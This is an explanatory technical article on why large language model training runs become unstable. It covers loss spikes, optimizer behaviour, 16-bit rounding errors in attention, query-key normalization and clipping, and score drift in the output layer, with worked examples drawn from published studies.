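# Training instability in large AI runs: causes, fixes, and consequences for prediction and control

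## How a large training run works and the ways it becomes unstable

Training instability is the failure of a neural network's training run to improve steadily. The error that training is meant to reduce jumps for a few steps, or climbs and stays high until engineers intervene. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are exposed to it because their runs last for weeks or months and make hundreds of thousands of successive changes to billions of numbers, so one bad stretch can damage the rest of the run. Engineers have reported such events at least since Google's PaLM model of 2022. Closed laboratories publish few of their training logs, so most public evidence comes from open projects. One of the fullest records covers K2-Horizon, a family of six open models. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which made the models, describes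 the runs in *K2-Horizon* (2026) and released the logs.

### One training step

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities, by repeating one short cycle.

Each training step begins with a batch, a sample of text from the training data. For the largest K2-Horizon model, which has 375 billion parameters, a batch held 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 34 million tokens. The run took 450,000 steps to process 15.1 trillion tokens.

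In the forward pass the network computes, at every position in the batch, the probability $p_n$ that it gives to the token that really comes next. The loss is the average surprise at those $N$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_n$$

The loss is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Uniform guessing over K2-Horizon's vocabulary of 250,624 tokens would give a loss of 12.4 nats. Near the end of the first phase of pretraining, the flagship's loss averaged 0.88, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.41 on the right token. Loss levels are comparable only on the same data. When the K2 Team moved to a new data mixture for the second phase, the loss was 1.10 over the first 100 steps, but that difference alone is weak evidence about the model's health.

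The backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter alone moved a little. The gradient norm is the gradient's size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Most large runs apply gradient clipping, which scales the whole gradient down when the norm exceeds a set limit (1.0 for K2-Horizon). Finally, the optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into parameter changes, updates every parameter, and the next batch begins.

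### From gradient to update

The simplest optimizer would subtract a small multiple of the gradient. AdamW, long the usual choice for language models, also scales each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient. Shi, Wang and Li (2026), in *MeqMuon*, set out its update as follows, where $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ and $\theta$ a parameter:

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

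$$\hat m_t=\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t=\frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_t-\eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The first moment $m$ is a running average of the gradient, and the second moment $v$ is a running average of its square. K2-Horizon used $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$, so the averages reach back roughly 10 and 20 steps. Both start at zero, and the terms with hats correct for the resulting bias. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

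Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ largely removes the effect of a gradient's scale on the step size. If one parameter's gradient holds steady at 0.001 and another's at 10, both parameters move by about $\eta_t$ per step. The factor $(1-\eta_t\lambda)$ applies weight decay, which slowly shrinks every parameter toward zero. At the K2-Horizon flagship's settings, it removes about one part in 100,000 per step.

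Muon is a newer optimizer that developers have used for several very large models, including DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. A gradient matrix is usually strong in a few directions and weak in many others, and a plain step would follow the strong ones. Muon accumulates past gradients into a momentum matrix, then replaces that matrix with an approximation of the nearest one whose directions all have equal strength, usually by five rounds of matrix multiplication. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that Adam adapts the step for each parameter independently, while Muon adapts it across the directions of a whole weight matrix. Muon updates only the matrices inside the network. In the standard recipe, as Shi and colleagues note, AdamW still updates the token embeddings and the output layer, so it can still cause problems there during a Muon run.

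Both optimizers need a learning rate, the $\eta_t$ above, which sets the size of the step. A low rate wastes compute, and a high one can move the parameters so far that the gradient no longer predicts how the loss changes, and the loss rises. Runs therefore begin with warmup, which gradually increases the rate from near zero while the weights are still close to random and the optimizer's averages rest on little data. The flagship took 4,500 steps to reach its peak of $1.4\times10^{-4}$. Larger models generally need lower peaks. Across the K2-Horizon family, the best rates fell roughly with the square root of the number of active parameters, from $8\times10^{-4}$ for the smallest model.

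Many runs then lower the learning rate along a smooth curve until the end, a phase called decay. The K2 Team did this only for its smallest model. For the larger models, it kept the rate at its peak throughout pretraining, averaged the last few checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) to get a similar effect, and lowered the rate in a later training stage. The team suspects that spikes kept appearing late in those runs because the rate stayed at its peak for so long.

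### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. The K2-Horizon flagship has 61 layers and represents each token by a list of 6,144 numbers called the hidden state. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the hidden state. This creates a residual path through the whole stack, and gradients can pass back along the same path. However, the corrections can accumulate and make the hidden state large.

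Normalization layers hold those sizes in check. The common type, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries:

$$y_j=\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i^2+\epsilon}}$$

Many models then multiply each entry by a learned gain. Before the gain, a typical entry has a size near 1, but a single entry can approach $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 78 for a vector of 6,144 numbers. The K2 Team judged this bound loose enough to threaten stability in wide models, and it normalized the vector in smaller groups in four of its six models.

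Inside each layer, attention moves information between tokens. Every token produces a query, a key and a value. The scaled dot product of one token's query with another's key is an attention logit, a raw score for how much the first token should draw on the second. A function called softmax turns a token's logits into weights that sum to one, and that token's output is the weighted average of the values.

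A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a layer has many such networks, called experts, and a router scores them and sends each token to a few. The flagship has 192 routed experts in most layers and uses eight for each token, plus one that all tokens share. This lets a model with 375 billion parameters use only 23 billion per token. Routing can also fail if a few experts receive most of the tokens, because the imbalance tends to reinforce itself.

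The output layer, at the end of the stack, multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. In the flagship, this matrix has about 1.5 billion entries. The multiplication produces one score per token, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

### Softmax ignores a common shift

Attention, the output layer and most routers all depend on softmax, and the Ling Team at Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company, traced loss divergence in MoE training largely to numerical trouble in softmax layers in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025). For scores $z_1,\dots,z_V$ the function is

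$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding the same number $c$ to every score multiplies each exponential by $e^c$, and this factor cancels between the numerator and denominator. For example, the scores 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and so do 102, 101 and 100.

A fact about gradients follows at once. Since the loss stays the same when all the scores move together, its rate of change in that direction is zero, and that rate is the sum of the separate gradients:

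$$\sum_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}=\frac{d}{dc}\,\mathcal{L}(z_1+c,\dots,z_V+c)\Big|_{c=0}=0$$

The gradient for each score at the output layer is $p_i-y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. If the second token in the example is correct, the gradients are +0.665, −0.755 and +0.090, which sum to zero. The gradients for one query's attention logits also always sum to zero, which *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls a conservation law.

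The loss does not constrain the average score, so the average can drift to hundreds or thousands. With exact arithmetic this drift is harmless, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Sixteen-bit arithmetic

Computers store numbers with limited precision. FP32, a 32-bit format, stores 23 binary digits of a number's fraction. BF16, the 16-bit format now used for most large-scale pretraining, covers almost the same range of sizes but stores only seven. Neighboring BF16 values between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$ are $2^{e-7}$ apart, so the gaps widen as the numbers grow.

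| Size of the number | Gap between BF16 values | Gap between FP32 values |
|---|---|---|
| near 5 | 0.03 | 0.0000005 |
| near 100 | 0.5 | 0.000008 |
| 512 to 1,024 | 4 | 0.00006 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 8 | 0.0001 |

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) give a small example of the damage rounding can do in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. Two scores of 0 and 1 yield probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. Subtracting 1,025 from both scores should leave the probabilities unchanged, but BF16 rounds both −1,025 and −1,024 to −1,024. Each probability then becomes 0.5, and no later correction can recover the lost difference.

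Rounding would also erase many updates. A weight of 0.1 has BF16 neighbors about 0.0005 away, so an AdamW step of 0.00014 would leave it unchanged. Developers therefore use mixed precision. They keep a master copy of the weights in FP32, where small steps accumulate, and convert to BF16 for the large matrix multiplications, which run much faster in that format. K2-Horizon's runs did this and also summed gradients across processors in FP32.

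### Kinds of instability

A fast spike is an abrupt rise in training loss that recovers within a few steps. In one example from the K2-Horizon flagship, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step and training continued unaffected. Much larger fast spikes can also recover.

A wide spike lasts many steps. In one, the flagship's loss began to climb at step 84,114 and rose from about 0.9 to 5.4. It stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still above its old level more than 400 steps after the climb began. In the Ling Team's experience, narrow spikes do little harm, whereas wide ones can hurt both stability and the quality of the model. The loss sometimes recovers from a wide spike. In *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, Bekman and Foreman (2024) call the training of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, almost perfect, although its loss spiked once and took 200 steps to recover.

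A run diverges when its loss rises and does not recover without intervention. This can happen without an initial spike. In the failed attempts to train a 104-billion-parameter predecessor of BLOOM, the loss sometimes began to rise without one. Each time the engineers resumed the run, it made a little progress and then diverged again.

Delayed divergence appears only after long healthy training. Chen, Dong and colleagues trained a model with 450 million parameters on a budget of 50 billion tokens. Training looked normal for the first 25 billion tokens, but then the gradient norm grew a thousandfold. The run finished with a loss 0.2 nats higher than an otherwise identical run that computed attention in FP32, which means the typical probability it gave the correct token was about 18% lower. No number overflowed, so no error message appeared.

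Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues call such failures time-bomb spikes. They count one when three evaluations in a row in the second half of a run have a loss at least 0.01 above the best so far. In their experiments with 28-million-parameter models, shorter runs at the same peak learning rate ended before the severe late growth appeared, so a short pilot can miss the problem. They raised learning rates to provoke failures in small models, so their failure rates are not an estimate of how often production runs break.

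Engineers recover from these events by resuming from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run that usually includes the optimizer's state as well as the weights. K2-Horizon's runs saved one about every 250 steps. A restart resumes from the latest checkpoint and is also the routine response to a broken processor. A rollback resumes from an earlier one, in the hope of starting before the trouble began. The discarded steps form an erased branch, and the steps that lead to the final model form the accepted trajectory. After the wide spike at step 84,114, the flagship went back to step 82,001 and trained through the same stretch without incident.

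### Measuring a spike

Loss is noisy and falls over time, so a fixed threshold suits only part of a run. The K2 Team scores each step against its recent past instead, with a robust z-score that it first used for an earlier model, *K2-V2* (2025). For loss $y_t$, with $m_t$ now standing for the median loss over a trailing window of 1% of the run,

$$z_t=\frac{y_t-m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

Here $\mathrm{MAD}_t$, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the losses in the window and their rolling medians. Multiplying $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation when the noise follows a bell curve. A spike episode starts when $z_t$ exceeds 5 and ends once $z_t$ has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

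In the one-step spike above, the loss reached 1.07, which was 0.18 above the baseline of 0.89 and gave a score of about 15. The usual fluctuation, which is the denominator of the score, was therefore about 0.012, and any loss above roughly 0.95 would have been flagged.

Medians matter because spikes distort ordinary averages. Suppose 151 steps in a window of 11,000 have a loss of 3 and the rest have a loss near 0.89. The standard deviation rises to about 0.25, so a later jump to 1.07 would have an ordinary z-score below 1. The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) would barely change.

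The score measures how unusual a step is, not how harmful it is, and a score of 15 that lasts one step may do no harm. It is also poorly suited to detecting slow failures. A loss that rises gradually over several windows raises its own baseline, so the score may never cross the threshold.

Each rollback costs money and delays the run, because the whole cluster has to repeat the discarded steps. The rollback from step 84,547 to step 82,001 discarded about 85 billion tokens of training. The Ling Team estimated a cost of 6.35 million RMB per trillion tokens for a model with a similar number of active parameters on high-end chips. At that rate, the rollback would cost about 540,000 RMB.

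## Attention scores that grow too large, and query-key normalization

Rollbacks are expensive, so developers try to remove known causes of instability before a run begins. One well-studied cause is that the raw attention scores between queries and keys can grow until the loss diverges.

### From larger weights to a diverging loss

Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which work side by side with their own weights. Within one head, the attention logit between token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key is

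$$z_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}=\frac{\|q_i\|\,\|k_j\|\cos\theta_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $d_h$ is the number of entries in each query and key, often 64 or 128, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two vectors. A logit can be large because the vectors point the same way or because they are long.

The head computes its queries and keys by multiplying the hidden state by two weight matrices. If training doubles both matrices, every logit quadruples, whereas an ordinary layer's output only doubles when its matrix does. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu et al., 2023) suggests that this is why attention logits are the first quantity in the network to become large. In the paper's failing runs, the queries and keys grew longer but did not become better aligned. The growth also occurred with a different function in place of softmax,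 so softmax does not cause it.

Softmax turns growth in the attention scores into a problem. If the scores 2, 1 and 0 become ten times as large, the first token's weight rises from 0.665 to 0.99995, so the head copies almost entirely from that token.

The gradient becomes erratic as well. For one query it is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial q}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_j p_j\,(k_j-\mu_k)(a_j-\mu_a)$$

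Here $p_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$, and $a_j$ is the rate at which the loss would rise with that weight. The terms $\mu_k$ and $\mu_a$ are the averages of the keys and the $a_j$, weighted by $p_j$. If one token holds nearly all the weight, every term in the sum is close to zero, so the query's gradient is too. If two tokens share the weight equally, the gradient is a quarter of $(k_1-k_2)(a_1-a_2)/\sqrt{d_h}$, which grows in proportion to the length of the keys. Long keys therefore produce tiny gradients for most queries and very large ones for a few.

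Updates also have larger effects. A change $\Delta q$ in a query shifts each logit by $\Delta q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}$, so the same step moves the logits ten times as far when the keys are ten times as long. A single update can then switch a head's attention from one token to another. Later layers then receive inputs that their weights do not fit, and the loss rises.

*NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a report on a model that makes predictions from data tables, proposes a further feedback loop. A head's output is larger when it concentrates on a few value vectors, because averaging many makes them partly cancel. Many transformers add that output to the residual path without normalizing it again. If the larger output lowers the loss for a while, training will favor still larger logits. The loop is a conjecture, but in a development run the attention scales grew before the gradient norm and loss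 jumped abruptly.

### Reproducing the failure in small models

Google researchers encountered this failure while training a vision model with 22 billion parameters. Few groups can afford repeated experiments at that size, but Wortsman and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that the same failure appears in small language models if the learning rate is high enough.

They trained transformers similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at sizes from a few million parameters up to 4.8 billion. Each run took 100,000 AdamW steps on web text, with 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step. For each size they tried seven peak learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3 and recorded the final validation loss $\ell(\eta)$. They summarized the results as learning-rate sensitivity, the average gap between the loss at each rate and the best loss $\ell^*$:

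$$\text{sensitivity}=\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\min(\ell(\eta),\,\ell_0)-\ell^*\big]$$

The measure caps each run's loss at its value at initialization, $\ell_0$, which limits the penalty for divergence. Suppose four of the seven learning rates reach a loss of 3.0 and the other three diverge. With a vocabulary of 32,101 tokens, $\ell_0$ is about 10.4, so the sensitivity is $\tfrac{3}{7}\times 7.4$, or about 3.2. A model that learned nothing at any rate would have a sensitivity of zero, so the measure is useful only alongside the losses.

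Without query-key normalization, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. With it, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, the highest tested. Normalization made models of every size much less sensitive to the learning rate, but sensitivity still rose with size. It rose faster with added layers than with added width, and a longer warmup reduced it.

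The researchers also predicted a failure in advance. They recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer at step 2,000 and found that every run where it exceeded 10,000 diverged. They fit a quadratic curve to the smaller models' logits and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would cross that level at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained this model, it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value. In a separate test, they forced the logits of a 10-million-parameter model to chosen sizes. The loss worsened at around 1,000, and at 10,000 it was higher than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers.

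These learning rates are extreme, since 0.3 is about 2,000 times the peak rate of the K2-Horizon flagship. Below the rate at which the unnormalized models broke down, the loss curves with and without normalization were indistinguishable, so normalization widened the range of safe learning rates but did not improve the model at rates that were already safe. The study also concerns slow divergence, not fast spikes.

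### Normalizing queries and keys

Query-key normalization, or QK-norm, rescales each query and key before the head takes their product. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, write the common version as

$$\hat q=\gamma_q\odot\frac{q}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d_h}\sum_{j}q_j^2+\epsilon}},\qquad \hat k=\gamma_k\odot\frac{k}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d_h}\sum_{j}k_j^2+\epsilon}},\qquad z=\frac{\hat q\cdot\hat k}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

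This is RMSNorm applied to queries and keys, with learned gains $\gamma_q$ and $\gamma_k$, where $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication. Wortsman and colleagues used LayerNorm, which is similar but also subtracts the vector's mean.

If all the gains equal 1, both vectors have length $\sqrt{d_h}$, so no logit can exceed $\sqrt{d_h}$, however large the weight matrices grow. For a head of dimension 64, that limit is 8. But the gains can still grow, and if every entry of both reached 10, the limit would rise from 8 to 800.

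In practice the gains grow, but by varying amounts. In Han and colleagues' 400-million-parameter models, the largest logit rose slowly and then leveled off. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* describes a run in which the gains and an additional learned scale kept growing. The loss stayed nearly constant and the gradient norm rose only late in the run, so QK-norm delayed the symptoms without stopping the growth.

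The limit on logit size also depends on whether heads are normalized separately or together. Some models, including OLMo 3, an open language model, normalize the queries of all heads in a layer as one long vector. With 32 heads of dimension 128, normalizing each head separately keeps every logit below about 11 before the gains are applied. If the heads share one normalization, a single head can account for all of the vector's length, which raises its limit to about 362. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes this failure in a language model that used the OLMo 3 arrangement with the Muon optimizer. A few heads came to dominate, their logits kept growing, and the gradient norm eventually spiked. Switching to per-head normalization, with all other settings unchanged, suppressed the growth.

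### Clipping the weights instead

The Kimi Team at Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, chose a different remedy for its 1.04-trillion-parameter model, which is unrelated to K2-Horizon. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that attention logits exploded more often when the team trained with Muon than with AdamW. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, the largest logit passed 1,000 within 15,000 steps. At that level, the team usually saw loss spikes and occasionally divergence.

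The team hypothesizes that Muon's updates, because they are equally strong in every direction, are more likely than Adam's to line up with the directions in which a weight matrix is already strong and to strengthen them further. The logits depend on the product of the query and key matrices, which compounds the growth.

QK-norm did not seem to suit the model's attention design. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) saves memory when the model generates text, because it stores a short compressed vector for each past token instead of full keys, and the full keys are what QK-norm normalizes. The team instead developed QK-Clip, which adjusts the weights after each optimizer update:

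1. During the forward pass, record the largest attention logit $S_{\max}$ in each head.
2. After the update, compare it with a threshold $\tau$, which was 100 for Kimi K2.
3. If $S_{\max}$ is larger, set $\gamma=\tau/S_{\max}$ and multiply the head's query and key weights by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ each.

A head with a largest logit of 400 gets $\gamma=0.25$, so both weight matrices shrink by half and its logits fall to a quarter of their size. Heads below the threshold are unchanged. In MLA, all heads share the part of the keys that carries position information, so QK-Clip does not change that part and instead scales the matching part of the queries by the full $\gamma$.

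Kimi K2's largest logit climbed quickly to 100 and stayed there until about 30% of the way through training, when it began to decline. *Kimi K2* reports that 12.7% of the heads triggered clipping at least once in the first 70,000 steps and none did afterward. The model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and its published loss curve, which is unsmoothed and omits only the very start, shows no spikes. The curve shows that a very large Muon run can be smooth with QK-Clip, but there was no run at that size without clipping to test whether QK-Clip alone made it smooth. In a small test of whether clipping does harm, a model with 3 billion parameters and a stricter threshold of 30 reached almost the same loss as one without clipping.

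QK-Clip has also been used outside language models. *DriveZero* (2026), a paper on a self-driving system, describes a vision model that used QK-Clip with a threshold of 1,000 and avoided the loss spikes seen without clipping. With QK-norm, that model's largest logit had reached 5,125.

The obstacle with MLA has since proved avoidable. Han and colleagues note that QK-norm consists of a fixed set of gains and one scale factor per vector. A model can include the key gains in the query calculation and store only the scale factor for each past key, which gives the same logits as normalizing the full keys. In their benchmark, this increased the time per generated token by 0.95% to 1.87%.

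They also compared QK-norm and QK-Clip in models with 400 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. QK-norm gave a lower loss throughout training and an average accuracy of 46.33 on a set of standard tests, against 44.75 for QK-Clip. In a stress test at ten times the usual learning rate, the QK-Clip run diverged at step 884, while the QK-norm run remained stable. This is probably because QK-Clip corrects a head only after measuring a logit that is already too large, and at a high learning rate a single update can overshoot far past the limit. However, these models were about 2,600 times smaller than Kimi K2, whose smooth run is evidence that clipping is adequate at ordinary learning rates.

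Another possible fix is to change the optimizer's step. Muon limits how far a layer's outputs move on average, but softmax responds to how far some scores move relative to others. In *Taming Softmax at the Limits of Muon*, Somasundaram, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2026) propose limiting the gap between the largest and smallest change in a set of scores. If that gap is $h$, at most $\tanh(h/4)$ of the probability can move between tokens, which is 0.46 for a gap of 2 and 0.76 for a gap of 4. Updates of the same average size can have either gap. In attention, the rule limits the change in the product of the query and key matrices, which sets the logits, while Muon limits the change in each matrix separately.

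### When rounding drives the growth

Arithmetic errors can also make attention logits grow. The clearest case is the delayed divergence of the 450-million-parameter model, whose gradient norm grew a thousandfold. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen and colleagues traced the failure to FlashAttention-3, widely used software that computes attention quickly on GPUs, mostly in BF16.

The problem occurred in only two of the model's 24 layers, where the logits had grown to thousands of times their normal size. The researchers froze the model at 33.6 billion tokens and recomputed only the backward pass through attention in those two layers, using FP32. The loss and every forward output stayed the same, but the median gradient norm fell from 5,354 to 18, so nearly all of the gradient had been numerical error.

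Part of the error came from the forward pass, where the software merges a multiplication and a subtraction into one rounded operation. Engineers already knew of this flaw but had treated it as rare. Separating the two operations stopped the thousandfold growth, but the query gradients still had a median error of 219% of their own size.

The remaining error came from a broken zero-sum rule. As with any softmax, the gradients $g_j$ for one query's logits sum to zero. The gradient for the query itself is $\alpha\sum_j g_jk_j$, with $\alpha=1/\sqrt{d_h}$. Adding the same vector $b$ to every key adds $\alpha b\sum_j g_j$, which is zero, so the gradient depends only on how the keys differ from one another. FlashAttention-3 rounds each $g_j$ to a BF16 value $t_j$ before this multiplication, and the rounded values sum to a small number $\rho$ that is usually not zero. With rounding errors $e_j=t_j-g_j$,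 the error in the query's gradient is

$$\alpha\sum_j e_j(k_j-\mu_k)+\alpha\rho\,\mu_k$$

The sum is ordinary rounding noise. The term $\alpha\rho\,\mu_k$ is a false gradient in the direction of the average key, and it grows as the keys get longer. It does the most damage when a head concentrates on one token, because the true gradient is then close to zero.

An example with four keys shows how large the error can be. Suppose the first entry of every key is 65,536, $\alpha$ is 1/8, and the logit gradients are $1+\tfrac{3}{1024}$, $-1$, $-\tfrac{3}{1024}$ and 0. These gradients sum to zero, so the first entry of the query's gradient should be zero. BF16 values just above 1 are 1/128 apart, so the first logit gradient rounds to 1 and the sum becomes $-\tfrac{3}{1024}$. The first entry of the query's gradient is then $-\tfrac{3}{1024}\times 65{,}536\times\tfrac18=-24$.

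Chen and colleagues' repair, GProj, restores the zero sum after rounding. It sums the rounded gradients $t_j$ to get $\rho$ and the rounded attention weights $r_j$ to get $m$, then replaces each $t_j$ with $t_j-\tfrac{\rho}{m}r_j$. In the example every weight is 1/4, so each rounded gradient rises by $\tfrac{3}{4096}$, and both the sum and the first entry of the query's gradient return to zero. GProj also keeps the corrected forward pass. It reduced the median error in query gradients from 219% to 0.34%, about the same as with FP32 attention.

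Chen and colleagues then trained the model from scratch with different versions of attention, using the same data order and starting weights each time. One version used key smoothing, an earlier remedy that subtracts the average key before computing attention.

| Attention version | Final loss | Logit scale in layer 11 at 33.6 billion tokens | Gradient norm at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3, unchanged | 1.866 | 51,057 | 31 |
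| Key smoothing | 1.903 | 17,272 | 233 |
| Corrected forward pass only | 1.679 | 49,158 | 0.11 |
| GProj | 1.665 | 7 | 0.09 |
| FP32 attention | 1.665 | 7 | 0.10 |

The loss and gradient norm looked healthy in the run that corrected only the forward pass, but its logits were thousands of times larger than those of the accurate runs, and its final loss was 0.014 higher. Since that run and the GProj run differed only in the backward pass, the rounding error itself must have driven the logits up. Longer keys then enlarged the error, which drove the logits higher still.

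GProj added 4.7% to the time of a complete training step on sequences of 4,096 tokens, compared with 33.4% for an optimized FP32 version. The overhead would be higher where attention takes a larger share of the step.

Rounding does not explain every case of instability. Chen and colleagues also trained three plain transformers with 102 million parameters at a normal learning rate and at four times that rate. The runs became unstable at the higher rate, but recomputing the gradient in FP32 at one of the worst moments barely changed it, with a norm of 4,989 against 4,914. The 450-million-parameter model was unusual because each layer drew on a learned mixture of all earlier layers' outputs, and the main comparison used a single seed. The researchers had turned off QK-norm, which would probably have shrunk the false gradient by limiting the length of the keys, but they did not test this.

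### Whether large models need QK-norm

Kimi K2 is the strongest evidence that large models don't always need QK-norm. The 450-million-parameter model also finished training without it when the arithmetic was accurate, and its logit scale at 33.6 billion tokens was below 30 in every layer.

Large logits also do not by themselves mean that training is failing. *MUON-RT* (2026) measured logits of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and between 26 and 28 of the model's heads exceeded Kimi K2's threshold of 100. During fine-tuning with either AdamW or Muon, the largest logit stayed within 1% of its original value. Fine-tuning is much shorter and gentler than pretraining, so this does not show that such logits are safe throughout a long run. It does suggest that steady growth is a better warning sign than any fixed level. Noisy data can also shift the level at which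 problems start.

QK-norm may also discard useful information. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, point out that a query's length controls how sharply a token focuses its attention, and a key's length controls how strongly a token attracts attention from others. QK-norm removes both signals. To test whether models use them, Tao and colleagues swapped key lengths between tokens in models with 190 million parameters. The loss rose by 0.188 nats with standard attention and by only 0.00012 with QK-norm.

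The same study trained models with and without QK-norm at five sizes, using the same data and seeds. At 190 million parameters, validation loss was 4.10 with QK-norm and 4.19 without it. The gap had vanished by 760 million parameters, and at 7 billion the losses were 2.90 with QK-norm and 2.89 without it. That difference is too small to favor either, so models with QK-norm seem able to make up for most of the lost information. Tao and colleagues also tested their own alternative, which passes the hidden state through sines and cosines before forming queries and keys. This limits the length of these inputs but keeps them sensitive to the hidden state's size. The alternative had the lowest loss at every scale, 2.86 at 7 billion parameters.

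QK-norm may do more harm on long documents. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) reports that it hurts models when developers extend them to longer texts, and that the per-head version is slightly worse than the layer-wide one. But the per-head version was the one that stopped logit growth under Muon in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, so developers may have to give up some long-text performance for stability.

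QK-norm is therefore best understood as a precaution. It matters most when the learning rate is high, the optimizer is Muon, or nobody has checked the accuracy of the attention software. Developers can also add it partway through training, as the Marin project did with its 32-billion-parameter model.

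## Drift in the output layer and the limits of 16-bit arithmetic

Query-key normalization limits the scores inside attention, but the output layer feeds a separate softmax, and its scores can also grow in magnitude until training fails. Google engineers described the problem in 2022 after training PaLM. Wortsman and colleagues later reproduced it in a model with only 2.4 million parameters, at a learning rate of 0.1. Despite query-key normalization, the model's output scores fell far below zero toward the end of training.

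### How AdamW moves the average score

The output layer is a matrix $E$ with one row $e_i$ for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. Token $i$'s score is $z_i=e_i\cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state. The gradient for that score is $p_i-y_i$, so the gradient for each entry of the matrix is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial E_{ij}}=(p_i-y_i)\,h_j,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{V}\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial E_{ij}}=h_j\Big(\sum_i p_i-\sum_i y_i\Big)=0$$

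The score gradients sum to zero, so each column of this gradient matrix also sums to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore changes individual rows but leaves the average row, $\mu=\frac1V\sum_i e_i$, unchanged. The average score is $\mu\cdot h$, so it has no tendency to grow without limit. Momentum also leaves $\mu$ unchanged, because it only adds up past gradients.

AdamW breaks the balance because it divides each entry by the root of that entry's own second moment. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the momentum in one column is 0.01, 0.01 and −0.02. The first two tokens have not appeared lately. Their gradients are small but have the same sign at every step, so the roots of their second moments are also about 0.01. The third token appears often, and its gradients swing between large positive and large negative values, so its root is 0.1. AdamW's normalized steps are then 1, 1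 and −0.2. They sum to 1.8, so the average row falls by 0.6 times the learning rate in that column.

Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, gives the exact change for any step. Leaving weight decay aside, column $j$ of the average row moves by

$$\Delta\mu_j=-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_i\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v_{ij}}+\epsilon},\;\hat m_{ij}\right)$$

where the covariance runs over the vocabulary. The drift would vanish if all tokens had the same second moment, but language makes them very unequal. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, measured second moments during training and found them roughly proportional to how often each token occurs in the data.

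Kar tested the prediction on a small classifier with 12 optimizers. Plain gradient descent, momentum methods and Muon kept the average row fixed up to rounding error, while Adam moved it by 0.66. Most Muon runs don't benefit from this, because they usually still train the output layer with AdamW. In Kar's small language model, the average score stayed at zero with momentum and reached −47 with Adam. Weight decay pulls the average row back toward zero, but a fairly strong setting of 0.1 reduced the drift only to −16.

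### Why the drift is harmless in exact arithmetic

Softmax ignores a common shift, so subtracting $\mu$ from every row leaves the predictions unchanged. The gradient that flows back into the rest of the network stays the same too:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial h}=\sum_i(p_i-y_i)(e_i-\mu)=\sum_i(p_i-y_i)\,e_i-\mu\sum_i(p_i-y_i)=\sum_i(p_i-y_i)\,e_i$$

With exact arithmetic, a run with drift would therefore produce the same model as a run without it. This holds only if the output layer has no weight decay and is separate from the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors. In models that use one matrix for both, the drift also changes the input vectors.

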